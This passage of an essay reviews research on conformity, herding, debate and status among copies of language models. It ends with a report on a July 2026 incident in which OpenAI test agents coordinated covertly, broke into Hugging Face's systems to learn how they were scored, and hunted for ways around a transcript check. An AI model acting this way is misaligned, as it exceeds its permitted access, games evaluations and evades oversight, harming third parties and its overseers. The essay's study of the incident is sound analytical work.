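$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i \sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j).$$

The first term removes agents whose memory changes, and the sum adds those that arrive at memory $k$. Chance no longer appears, so the same starting point always leads to the same end. For most models and pairs of words, the only stable ends are agreement on one word or agreement on the other. (Large Llama populations choosing between "less" and "more" never settled, because neither agreement was stable.)

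This also suggests how a preference can reverse. The solo baseline measures only the row of the table for an empty memory. After several mixed meetings, the same copy uses other rows, where its probabilities may favor the other option. These tables differ between models. All four models had nearly the same starting preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and populations of the other two models settled on "his".

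Reversal is the clearest evidence of influence in the study, since copies that merely shared a preference would never agree on the opposite. But because the copies share weights, they all follow the same table, and in a large population that table determines which word wins. Dividing the agreement into a part due to influence and a part due to shared causes would be a mistake, because the copies reach agreement by influencing one another and their shared weights determine where that influence leads.

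Again, no agent needs to want approval or rank. The prompt asks the model to predict, as an outside observer, what "Player 1" should choose, which the researchers did to avoid triggering the models' safety training. They also tried a version in which agents exchanged short justifications. Created preferences still appeared and grew stronger with size, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversal does too. It is also unclear how far results from a game about two words apply to groups with real work to do.

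### Eight worlds with the same songs

Music Lab, an experiment with people, offers another way to separate influence from shared taste. Salganik, Dodds and Watts let participants listen to 48 unknown songs and download those they liked. Some participants saw no information about others, while the rest were divided into eight "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. If people only share a taste, all eight worlds should produce roughly the same hits, but if they follow one another, chance differences in early downloads can make a song a hit in one world and a failure in another.

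Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated this in October 2026 with 13 models and 168,480 agents (*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*). Each population used one model, but every agent had a persona with an age, a sex, a country and two favourite kinds of music. The songs were made with a music generator so that no model could know them from training. The agents received only titles and lyrics. Each chose four of the 48 titles, read those lyrics, and decided which songs to recommend.

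The researchers ran 17 worlds for each model. One world of 1,440 agents showed no recommendation counts and served as the solo baseline. Eight worlds of 720 agents showed how many times each song had already been recommended, with the titles in random order (weak influence). Eight more showed the same counts but listed the most recommended songs first (strong influence).

Two measures capture the result. The first, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares a song's share of recommendations in an influence world, $p_w$, with its share in the independent world, $p_{\text{ind}}$:

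$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_w(i)\,\log\frac{p_w(i)}{p_{\text{ind}}(i)}.$$

The first measure is zero when each song has the same share in both worlds. If there were only two songs, equally popular when people choose alone but split 80 to 20 in an influence world, it would be about 0.19. The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two influence worlds that started out the same.

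Every model diverged from its solo baseline in both conditions. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models that reason before answering diverged much less than the others. Under strong influence, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while that of the small Gemma 3 4B was more than eight times the human figure.

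Unpredictability was close to zero when agents chose alone and much higher when they saw counts. Shared weights can't be the whole explanation, because they were the same in all eight worlds and would have pushed every world towards the same songs. Early accidents mattered so much that, under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent world did, for all 13 models.

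People's choices also moved away from the songs' independent appeal at first, but then partly returned to it. In 15 of the 16 human influence worlds, downloads matched that appeal better in the second half than in the first. For the models, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. The match might still have improved if the model worlds had run longer.

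The comparison with people is rough, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. People heard music, chose how many songs to try and downloaded what they liked, while the agents read lyrics, examined exactly four songs and made recommendations. Letting agents examine 12 songs reduced divergence and unpredictability, though the main patterns remained. So part of the herding comes from the four-song limit, because an agent choosing among 48 titles has little information except its persona and the number beside each title.

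An agent could reasonably use that number as evidence, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the recommendations come from copies of one model and the later copies were partly following the earlier ones.

The study includes the first two arms of the test and part of the third. The prompt gives the number of earlier recommendations without mentioning who made them, so the agents can't have been deferring specifically to copies of themselves. A stricter third arm would show the same numbers under a label with no social meaning, such as a file number, to check whether models simply favour larger numbers. The fourth arm doesn't apply, since no agent had a rank and the prompt didn't tell agents to follow the crowd.

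Again, a wish for status isn't needed to explain the agents' behavior. Each agent acted once, received no reward for agreeing and never met anyone who could judge it. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in all its reasoning logs, but we would also expect this of an agent that uses popularity as a clue.

In this experiment, influence led identical populations to different outcomes, while in large naming games it led them all to the same one. The results probably differ because the agents learn about one another in different ways. A running total preserves the effect of an early accident where everyone can see it, whereas agents that remember only five private meetings soon lose track of it. Divergence between parallel worlds is therefore good evidence of influence, but influence can also be present when the worlds agree.

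### Whether debate adds anything to a vote

In multi-agent debate, a popular way of using copies, several copies answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for two or more rounds, and then a vote settles the result. Such groups often do better than one copy, but a group that votes without any conversation may also do better. Testing whether the conversation helps therefore requires comparing the debate with a vote held without one.

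Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made that comparison in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. The table gives each model's average accuracy. For debate, it uses the best of nine versions for each model.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate among five copies | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote among five copies, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

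Voting was more accurate than debate for both models. For Qwen, the whole lead comes from one set of arithmetic problems, where the vote was right 99 per cent of the time and the debate 76 per cent. Over the other six sets, debate was ahead by a fraction of a percentage point. For Llama, voting was still ahead when the arithmetic problems were left out.

Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why debate among copies should add so little. They represent a copy's belief as a tally of points for each possible answer, so that a copy with 6 points for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. In each round, the copy adds one point for every answer that it reads. Five such copies will on average produce three right answers and two wrong ones, and the new belief in the right answer is then

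$$\frac{6+3}{10+5} = 0.6,$$

which is where it started. In a particular debate, all five copies might happen to be right, which would raise the belief to 11/15, or only one might be, which would lower it to 7/15. These accidents balance out. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale, meaning that the best forecast of its next value is its present value.

If the five copies draw their answers independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote before any debate is right about 68 per cent of the time. On questions where the copies favour the wrong answer, voting lowers accuracy, and in this model debate doesn't improve it on average.

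In the theory, copies influence one another in every round without becoming more accurate. It assumes that they count one another's answers and have no wish to please anyone, but it leaves out their arguments. A copy that reads a correct proof learns more than which answer a peer chose, and if good arguments persuade more than bad ones, beliefs should drift towards the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves a version of this for copies that report their confidence, when more confident copies are more likely to be right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a theory by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. Their theory is compatible with the first because the two make different assumptions about what copies learn from one another.

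Experiments suggest that any advantage of debate is small. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models. Debate among three agents over three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three sets of questions. Compared with a vote over nine separate answers, which allows the same number of attempts, debate had no advantage on two of the sets and did 2.3 points worse on the third. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

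A debate also gives each copy a second chance to think, which can improve its answer without any influence from its peers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) controlled for this by letting copies of a 32-billion-parameter model revise their answers alone. The model's base accuracy was 51.5 per cent. Copies that debated reached 58.6 per cent, while copies that revised alone reached 63.0 per cent and the debate used 3.1 times as many tokens. Without the solo revisions, a researcher would have wrongly credited the debate with a gain of about 7 points.

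Debate sometimes corrects mistakes that a vote would have kept. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams running on one model overturned 42.9 per cent of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 63.7 per cent for teams of different models. Copies can evidently correct one another's errors, but a different model is more likely to have a reason to disagree.

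## When a status effect is only an instruction in the prompt

Suppose an operator wants payroll copy A to have the last word over copies B and C. The operator can write in B and C's instructions, "A is a chartered accountant with twenty years' experience." This is a status cue, and B and C have to work out what it implies about a tax question. The operator can instead write, "If you and A disagree, use A's figure." This is an order to defer, which B and C can obey without any opinion of A and would obey just as well if A were a trainee.

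Expectation states theory is about cues, and the Air Force experimenters excluded orders by making sure their imaginary captain could not command anyone. Cues and orders are harder to separate in language models, because both reach a copy as text in its context, and developers train models to follow instructions in that text. A title falls between the two. "A is the lead reviewer" is information, but lead reviewers usually decide things, so B may reasonably take it as a hint to obey. If A's own prompt begins "You are the lead reviewer", A may take this as a direction to play the part and stop listening to juniors.

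### Two models rate a film review

The most direct test of rank between copies is Barkett's adaptation of the Air Force experiment. Each trial has four steps:

1. Two models read the same film review and separately rate its sentiment from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive).
2. Each model learns that it has a partner. In most conditions it also learns the partner's credentials, and that the partner can see its own.
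3. Each sees both ratings.
4. Each gives a final rating, after reading that it is legitimate to take the partner's judgement into account and that only accuracy matters.

A model counts as deferring if its rating moves more than 0.01 toward its partner's first rating. Every trial uses new instances, so no pair has interacted before.

In the conditions with unequal status, the prompts labeled one model the "senior expert and team leader" and the other the "junior trainee". Each pair was either two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, or one GPT-4.1 nano and one GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model.

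| Pair | Status in the prompts | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
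| GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo | None given | 75.8% | 75.4% |

The junior copy deferred 35 percentage points more often than the senior copy. When the copies had equal status, the gap was 1.6 points. Both copies had the same weights and read the same review, so the prompts must have caused nearly all of the larger gap.

The thesis's methods chapter twice gives the sample size as 50 trials per condition, but its results table gives between 497 and 499. The larger number is almost certainly right, because 24.1 per cent of 50 is not a whole number of trials and the published margins of error fit a sample of about 500. With about 500 trials per condition, the 35-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

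### Credentials alone, and whose judgement takes precedence

In Barkett's pilot, the prompts described credentials and expertise, such as a doctorate and 18 years of experience, but included no instruction about who should give way. The gap was 6 points and not statistically significant (p = .23). The prompts in the main experiment named a leader and a trainee and specified whose judgement "takes precedence", and the gap rose to 35 points.

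Barkett concludes that the models were following a procedure rather than reacting to a social signal. A doctorate is a fact about the partner, whereas telling a trainee to give the senior expert's judgement significant weight is an instruction about how to combine two numbers, and training rewards models for carrying out instructions. If the models had formed expectations about ability as people do, the credentials alone should have led them to give the partner's judgement more weight, especially since the credentials concerned the task itself.

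The difference between the two gaps is good evidence that the wording matters, but the pilot is much weaker evidence that credentials alone have no effect. A gap of 6 points with a p-value of .23 implies a 95 per cent interval from roughly −4 to 16 points. That interval includes both gaps found among the Air Force sergeants, 6 points for rank alone and 14 with test scores added, so credentials may affect models about as much as they affect people. The 35-point gap has no counterpart in those human results.

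Barkett also concludes that models, unlike people, do not carry prestige over from one field to another. The experiment could not show this, because every description of status was about skill at the task. To test the claim, a researcher would have to tell a model that its partner was, say, a decorated pilot, and then ask both of them about film reviews.

The new prompts also added titles and a statement of precedence at the same time. The fourth arm of the test described earlier, which keeps the roles and removes the instruction to defer, would separate their effects, but the thesis has no such condition.

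Research on conflicting instructions offers some indirect evidence that models follow a ranking more reliably when the prompt marks it clearly than when they must infer it from where the text appears. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of rules that no answer could satisfy together, such as writing at least ten sentences and fewer than five. They put one rule in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed only the higher-ranking rule 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 44 per cent when the prompt stated which rule should win, and to 77 per cent when it also labelled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2". For GPT-4o, the statement alone lowered the rate from 47 to 37 per cent, but the statement and labels together raised it to 71 per cent.

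In the final version of the paper, however, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) report that social framings such as authority, expertise and consensus influenced models more than the division between system and user did. They suggest that models learned these social structures from human text in the first stage of training. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which reuses the tests, describes the framings. The prompt attributes one rule to a chief executive and the conflicting one to an intern, or one to a paper in *Nature* and the other to a personal blog, or one to 90 per cent of surveyed experts and the other to a minority. The prompt does not state that the chief executive outranks the intern, so a cue alone can evidently influence a model.

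But these cues decide which of two orders a model follows. A model that writes ten sentences because the chief executive wants ten has not revised any judgment. It could be very sensitive to who gives the orders without deferring to that person's opinion of a film.

### A title without an order

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, came closer to running the missing condition. Over twelve turns in total, two agents discussed which of two pieces of writing was better. The prompt called the first agent "General Public" and gave the second agent one of nine titles, including Judge, Supervisor and Expert. The rest of the prompt was the same for both agents, including a request to think critically for themselves.

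In one experiment the researchers also held the conversation constant. They took discussions between two agents both called General Public, gave the second speaker a title afterwards, and asked for each agent's verdict at several points. For one of the two sets of texts, the table shows how often the first speaker's verdict matched the one the second speaker gave at turn 2.

| Model and name of the second speaker | First speaker at turn 1 | First speaker at turn 4 |
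|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, General Public | 91.3% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o, Expert | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek R1, General Public | 93.8% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek R1, Expert | 85.0% | 98.8% |

The first speaker had not yet heard from its partner at turn 1, so the lower starting figures come from the second speaker, which agreed less with what it had just read when it was named Expert. With DeepSeek R1, the first speaker then adopted its partner's position almost completely, but it did so to the same extent when the partner had no title. Choi, Kwon and colleagues conclude that the titled agents held their positions while the untitled ones were flexible with every partner. An observer who saw only the final agreement would probably call it deference to an expert.

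GPT-4o's figures are harder to interpret because its titled agents often scored the two texts equally and the first speaker rarely adopted a tie. When the researchers excluded those cases, GPT-4o behaved much more like DeepSeek R1.

These results suggest that rank can affect models without explicit orders to defer, since nobody told the Expert to prevail. They do not show that other agents esteemed the Expert. The clearest effect was on the agent that received the title in its own prompt, and "You are now Expert" is itself an instruction about how to behave, though not about whom to obey.

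Choi, Kwon and colleagues also report that titles implying expertise or personal respect had more influence than formal ones. With GPT-4o on the same set of texts, agreement in free discussion rose by about 7 points on average when the partner's title was Specialist, Expert or Attorney, and by about 3 when it was Judge, Foreman or Management. We would expect the reverse if the agents were only obeying whoever had the right to give orders. However, agreement between the two untitled agents in the other experiment rose by 7.5 points, so differences of this size are weak evidence about titles.

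### Whether ability outweighs rank

Barkett claims that a difference in ability between models matters more than the status in their prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred to GPT-4.1 nano in 77.9 per cent of trials with equal status, whereas the second of two GPT-4.1 nano copies deferred in 44.1 per cent. Making GPT-3.5 Turbo the senior barely changed its behaviour. Barkett suggests that the models implicitly detect which of them is more capable, and that status labels cannot override this.

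The prompts contained almost no information about which model was more capable. When they gave no status, they included only the fact that there was a partner and the number the partner had chosen. Nothing identified the partner as GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4.1 nano, and in the equal-status condition both models had the same description. This is a reason to doubt that a group of copies is a special case, in which rank matters only because ability is equal.

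The results also suggest that the models weren't recognising ability. Under equal status, the stronger model, GPT-4.1 nano, deferred to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7 per cent of the time, almost as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred to it. GPT-4.1 nano deferred to a copy of itself only 42.5 per cent of the time, whereas a model that recognised ability should defer more to its copy than to a weaker model.

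A simpler explanation begins with the way Barkett counts deference. A model can move towards its partner's rating only if the two first ratings differ. Let $d$ be the share of trials in which they differ by enough to count, and $m$ the chance that a model then moves towards its partner. The deference rate is

$$d \times m.$$

Two copies that read the same review will often choose the same number, such as 0.85, and two different models will do so less often. Suppose every model moves towards its partner in 95 per cent of disagreements, whoever the partner is. Copies that disagree in 45 per cent of trials will then have a deference rate of about 43 per cent, and different models that disagree in 79 per cent will have a rate of about 75 per cent. These are roughly the published figures, and no assumption about ability is needed to calculate them.

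This is an inference, because Barkett does not report how often the first ratings were identical, but the published margins of error support it. If two equal-status copies had decided independently whether to move, the 95 per cent interval for the gap between their deference rates would extend about 6 points either side of 1.6. The published interval is 0.4 to 3.0. An interval that narrow implies that in about 98 per cent of trials either both copies moved towards each other or neither did. We would expect this if whether the copies moved depended almost entirely on whether their first ratings differed. It would also happen if both copies ignored small disagreements and responded to large ones, which the summary figures cannot rule out. The experiment's script logged every response, so anyone with the logs could settle this by counting only the trials in which the first ratings differed.

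The same problem affects part of the result for rank. The system prompts assigned the roles before the models gave their first ratings, so a "senior expert" and a "junior trainee" had different contexts and may have disagreed more often than two copies with equal status. They must have disagreed in at least 59.2 per cent of trials, since the junior deferred that often. Some or all of the increase in the junior's rate of deferring, from 44 to 59 per cent, could come from more frequent disagreement.

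The fall in the senior's deference rate from 42.5 to 24.1 per cent is the more secure half of the finding, because more disagreement would have raised that rate. In the mixed pairs, GPT-4.1 nano's rate similarly fell from 75.7 to 37.1 per cent when it was the senior and hardly changed when it was the junior. Together with the agents that held their positions when named Expert, this suggests that a high rank more reliably makes a model hold its position than a low rank makes it yield. Models that already move in nearly every disagreement have little room to become more deferential.

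GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, deferring in 74 to 78 per cent of trials under every description, including the one that made it the senior expert. Its tendency to defer to GPT-4.1 nano may outweigh its assigned rank, but more likely this part of the prompt has little effect on it. Pairing a senior and a junior copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo would distinguish these explanations, but every same-model pair in the thesis used GPT-4.1 nano.

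### Principals and teachers

If an order to defer produces most of the 35-point gap, rank should have a smaller effect without one. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave agents personas from 14 pairs of occupations, such as principal and teacher or head coach and assistant coach. Human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5 per cent of the sampled pairs. The personas described jobs and interests and included no instruction to obey. The agents in each conversation were copies of one model with different personas.

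In the persuasion test, one agent tried to change the other's mind about a subject such as school funding. The first two turns came from an existing set of dialogues, and the agents wrote the rest. GPT-5 judged whether the persuader had changed the other agent's mind, and human annotators agreed with it about 80% of the time. The researchers ran the test with the higher-status agent as the persuader and again with the lower-status one.

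They also measured how far the agents adapted their style. Suppose pronouns make up 1 per cent of a principal's words to other principals, and 4 per cent of a teacher's words to other teachers. The principal has adapted if pronouns make up closer to 4 per cent than 1 per cent of their words to a teacher. The score counts how many of eight types of common word, including articles, prepositions and pronouns, show this shift.

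| Model | Persuaded by low status | Persuaded by high status | Style score, low status | Style score, high status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Phi | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 4.2 | 4.0 |

High-status personas persuaded more often with every model, by 1.6 to 6.4 points. Agents were also 2.0 to 3.7 points more likely to comply with a harmful request from a superior than from a subordinate. These gaps are close to the 6 points that credentials produced in Barkett's pilot. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but the available evidence suggests that rank without orders has an effect of less than 10 points.

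Even these small gaps may not be due to deference. The same model wrote the persuader's lines, and it may have argued better or more confidently as a principal than as a teacher. To isolate status, the researchers would have to show the listener the same words from both. The study also had no condition with equals, so it is unclear whether high rank increased persuasion or low rank reduced it.

Vijjini and colleagues suggest that larger models are less susceptible to rank, but their evidence for this is shaky for Llama. Llama 3.1 70B has a gap of 1.6 points in the paper's main results, but in the turn-by-turn results its gap is more than 5 points at every stage of the conversation, nearly as large as the 8B model's.

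Among people, the speaker with less power usually adapts their style more. The agents in the Llama, Qwen and Phi conversations adapted to each other on six or seven of the eight types of word whatever their rank, and the slightly higher scores for low status were not statistically significant. (Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* nevertheless reports that subordinates adapted more.) The GPT models scored about 4 out of 8, as expected by chance. Mutual adaptation doesn't need a social explanation, because both agents ran on the same model and read the same conversation, and a language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it.

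The agents did copy one habit of powerful people. Human leaders say "we" more and "I" less than their subordinates do, and the high-status personas in four of the six models did the same. With GPT-4.1, words like "I" and "my" made up 1.7 per cent of a superior's words and 2.3 per cent of a subordinate's. A model can write convincingly like a boss even when the subordinate adapts to the boss no more than the boss adapts to the subordinate. This is easier to explain if the model has learned how each character talks than if it has learned how people respond to rank.

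In a further test, the researchers defined authority bias in the prompt and asked the agents to show none of it. With GPT-5, high-status personas then succeeded in persuading others 1.8 per cent of the time and low-status personas 1.6 per cent. This nearly closed the gap, but the agents also almost stopped persuading each other. If they had only stopped favouring superiors, low-status personas should still have succeeded about 15.7 per cent of the time, as before. GPT-5 seems to have treated the instruction as an order not to be persuaded by anyone. Llama 3.1 8B changed much less, and its gap was still 4.9 points.

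### Role prompts in real deployments

A developer might reply that the effects still matter, because role prompts are how real systems create rank. Choi, Kwon and colleagues note that ChatDev and MetaGPT, which write software with groups of agents, use roles such as chief technology officer, programmer and product manager, and that AutoGen has a Commander and a Writer. A programmer assigns these positions in the prompt, so no agent has to earn one through years of good work. If a sentence in the prompt makes a junior copy abandon a correct tax rate in an experiment, it can do the same in a payroll office, and employees will be underpaid whether the copy is responding to status or only following an instruction.

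This reply is right, because an effect can be an artifact in a study of status and still cause errors in practice. It may even be a more serious cause of errors than human rank. Barkett points out that a hierarchy among people forms gradually, while a role in a prompt can take effect in millions of instances at once.

Status theory is still a poor guide to what a group of copies will do next when the prompt assigns the ranks, because a copy can keep its rank however bad its work is, as a person can keep an office. If B defers to A because the prompt tells it to, the operator doesn't need to improve A's reputation or encourage B to be braver. Changing "use A's figure" to "check A's figure against the tax tables" may be enough.

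The size of a laboratory effect also carries over only to prompts that resemble those in the experiment. The 35-point gap comes from prompts that state whose judgement takes precedence. Many deployed roles mainly divide up the work; for example, the programmer writes the code and the reviewer reads it. The smaller effects of titles and personas are probably a better guide to those roles.

An order of precedence can be useful. If two copies disagree about a tax rate, they still have to put one number on the payslip, and a rule that A decides will produce one. But A has the same weights as B, so A's senior title is no reason to think A is right. The rule does the least damage if B records its own answer first and A has to look at it, because the best-supported finding about senior copies is that they revise their answers less.

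In some systems, agents write one another's prompts. Suppose A divides up the payroll and writes the instructions for B and C, including the sentence "use my figure". B and C are then obeying an instruction, and their deference will disappear if a researcher deletes that sentence. Under the fourth arm of the test, the deference is a prompt artifact. But because A wrote the sentence, it is also real influence by one agent on two others. To tell which description fits, a researcher has to know who wrote the prompt as well as what it contained.

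## A real case: the OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents that each had their own task and were meant to work alone. Their prompts didn't assign ranks. Some of the agents found a way to leave one another messages, and within a day a few were handing out work that others did. Although nobody designed this as an experiment, it is a valuable case because the group produced its own organisers. In most experiments on rank and conformity, researchers make up the titles or the peers.

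The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the researchers work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning during six days at OpenAI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers left much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the events. These copies made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The researchers warn that this may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

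### How 1,200 agents found one another

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which many tasks had no permitted solution. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that could not solve its task posted a request for help where other agents could read it. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

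About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used "exact duplicate" only for a copy with the same task, which makes sense given that nearly all of them had the same weights. They often understood messages that look far too short to an outsider. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models doing the same or similar work.

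The agents on the board were an unrepresentative sample of those that OpenAI had started. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Most members therefore had the same kind of problem, as well as the same weights, before they read any messages.

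### The founder and its successor

About ten hours after the first request, a new agent introduced itself to the founder. It had the same task but a much larger budget, so it could run for longer. It asked for the founder's notes and promised to give credit. The founder reasoned that this duplicate could take over the research, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The successor chose a name that also began with PHASEONE. Wijk and colleagues at first thought the word referred to a phase of some project.

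The successor soon became a leading organiser. It reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything", and it sent hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often divided up and passed on. While active, it sent roughly 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20 per cent on 9 July but had fallen to about 5 per cent by 11 July, when it was less active and other coordinators were more active. Of 30 agents the researchers sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was so small, the true share of agents could be between about a sixth and nearly half.

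These figures measure how often the successor tried to direct others and how far its requests travelled, but not how many agents did what it asked or whether any of them respected it. Copies can also benefit from an organiser without respecting it, because copies in similar situations tend to have the same idea. The successor noted in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". If payroll copies A, B and C are all about to check the same file, any one of them can help by telling the others to check something else, and it doesn't matter which one does.

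Having a lot of time left seems to have helped agents lead. The founder stepped aside for a copy that could run longer. The successor often chose long-running agents as recruiters, and these recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets to carry out risky experiments. Seniority among people usually depends on how long they have served, but here it had more to do with how long an agent could still run. JAN183411's rise looks more like prestige, because it became a coordinator of the attack soon after an important technical success, though it also had a large budget.

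### Holds, vetoes and signatures

The agents developed rules for sharing resources. They marked a message HOLD to ask others to wait, used a VETO to reject a plan, and made an "owner" responsible for a file or project. In one team, a file that agent B owned disappeared while B was not responding. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to put it back, because only B was supposed to make changes. D recalled that in a similar emergency another agent had waited and then acted. D announced a countdown, received no objection and restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

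The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and treated their silence as consent. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and suspected recklessness or malice. But a veto could also work. When an agent suggested emailing a real person to ask for access to some data, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent dropped the idea.

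Owning something on the board was more like holding an office than having status. Other agents left B's file alone because it was B's, whatever they thought of B's abilities. This kind of ownership depends on knowing who posted each message, but anyone could post on the board under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had mixed up two names, accidentally posted as another agent and set off something it had not intended. A different agent raised the concern that some messages might be deliberate forgeries.

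Within about an hour of the confession, one of the organisers introduced digital signatures, which let readers check that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, a tiny share of the traffic. One of them planned to sign only important permissions and acknowledgements. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

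Human colleagues rarely need such a system, because they recognise one another by face, voice and way of working. Copies of one model have the same skills and tend to write alike, so the name on a message may be almost the only sign of who sent it. A signature ties that name to a key, but an agent could pass its key to a successor as easily as it passes on its notes.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

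Many of the agents had found a forbidden shortcut to the answers. After reading a published paper about the test, they concluded that the scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had taken the shortcut. They called such agents "poisoned". The group spent much of its effort looking for a way around this supposed check, and some of that work required an agent to risk crashing its own run or making its task impossible to finish.

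Some agents volunteered. One promised to report back after an experiment but never posted again, and the others warned against repeating the experiment. Recruiters pressed agents that hesitated. KAM1196A agreed to take part, reasoning that "We should obey collective", then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. In its reasoning, KAM1196A weighed a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, and decided that "continuity and fairness" required it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did.

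Other agents put their own task first. One agent proposed a kind of risky experiment and prepared to run it, but cancelled minutes before finishing because it thought the danger to its own result was too great.

The case for sacrifice depended on a mistake, because OpenAI's scorer did not examine transcripts and a poisoned agent could still have passed. If KAM1196A kept its promise, it probably gave up needlessly on a task that it could have passed.

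### Morris's tribe

Michael Morris, a cultural psychologist at Columbia University, thinks the agents behaved like a human tribe. His *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026) contrasts tribes with swarms, such as flocks of birds, whose members respond only to their neighbours. Morris says human culture depends on three instincts. People imitate their peers, which creates norms. They emulate those with prestige, which creates shared ideals and makes people willing to sacrifice for the group. They also keep up the ways of the past, which creates lasting institutions. Morris finds all of this on the board, in the commands agents used to coordinate, in their sacrifices and in the signatures. He adds that it emerged in the same steps as in human evolution, but much faster.

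Others have also described the case in human terms. Olcott (2026) suggests in *AI for the Common Good?* that it holds a lesson about solidarity. A podcast claimed that the agents formed a series of secret civilisations, a claim Newport questions in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*

Parts of Morris's comparison fit well. Agents followed conventions that others had started, and a later group that rediscovered the board after 13 July adopted the earlier group's practice of signing. The order of the steps is more doubtful, because the founder passed on its notes on the first morning, before anyone had set up a personal mailbox, and agents were already taking risks for one another that morning. Morris also compares the agents' interest in altering their records to the way human communities manage impressions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents wanted to satisfy an automated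 scorer and rarely considered what people might think.

### Shared goals, shared news and training

The main alternative explanation is that the agents had the same goal, read the same news and came from a model that had learned to collaborate in training. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to one another through an official tool. When it reviewed the research model's training, it found rare cases in which agents without that tool had improvised their own channels and training had reinforced this. The agents that built the July board came from a model that had trained while an earlier board existed. If training rewarded collaboration, copies may ask for help and accept assignments without admiring anyone or feeling that they belong to a group.

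Rao had objected to social readings of the case in *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* before Morris published his. In the essay, written with AI assistance, Rao argues that a real resemblance brings a familiar story to mind, and that readers then treat the rest of the story as if the evidence supported it. An agent that uses the last of its budget to help others resembles a person who makes a sacrifice, but this doesn't establish that the agent is loyal or cares whether it dies. Rao mentions other possible causes of the cooperation, including teamwork learned in training, the imitation of roles, general helpfulness and ordinary reciprocity.

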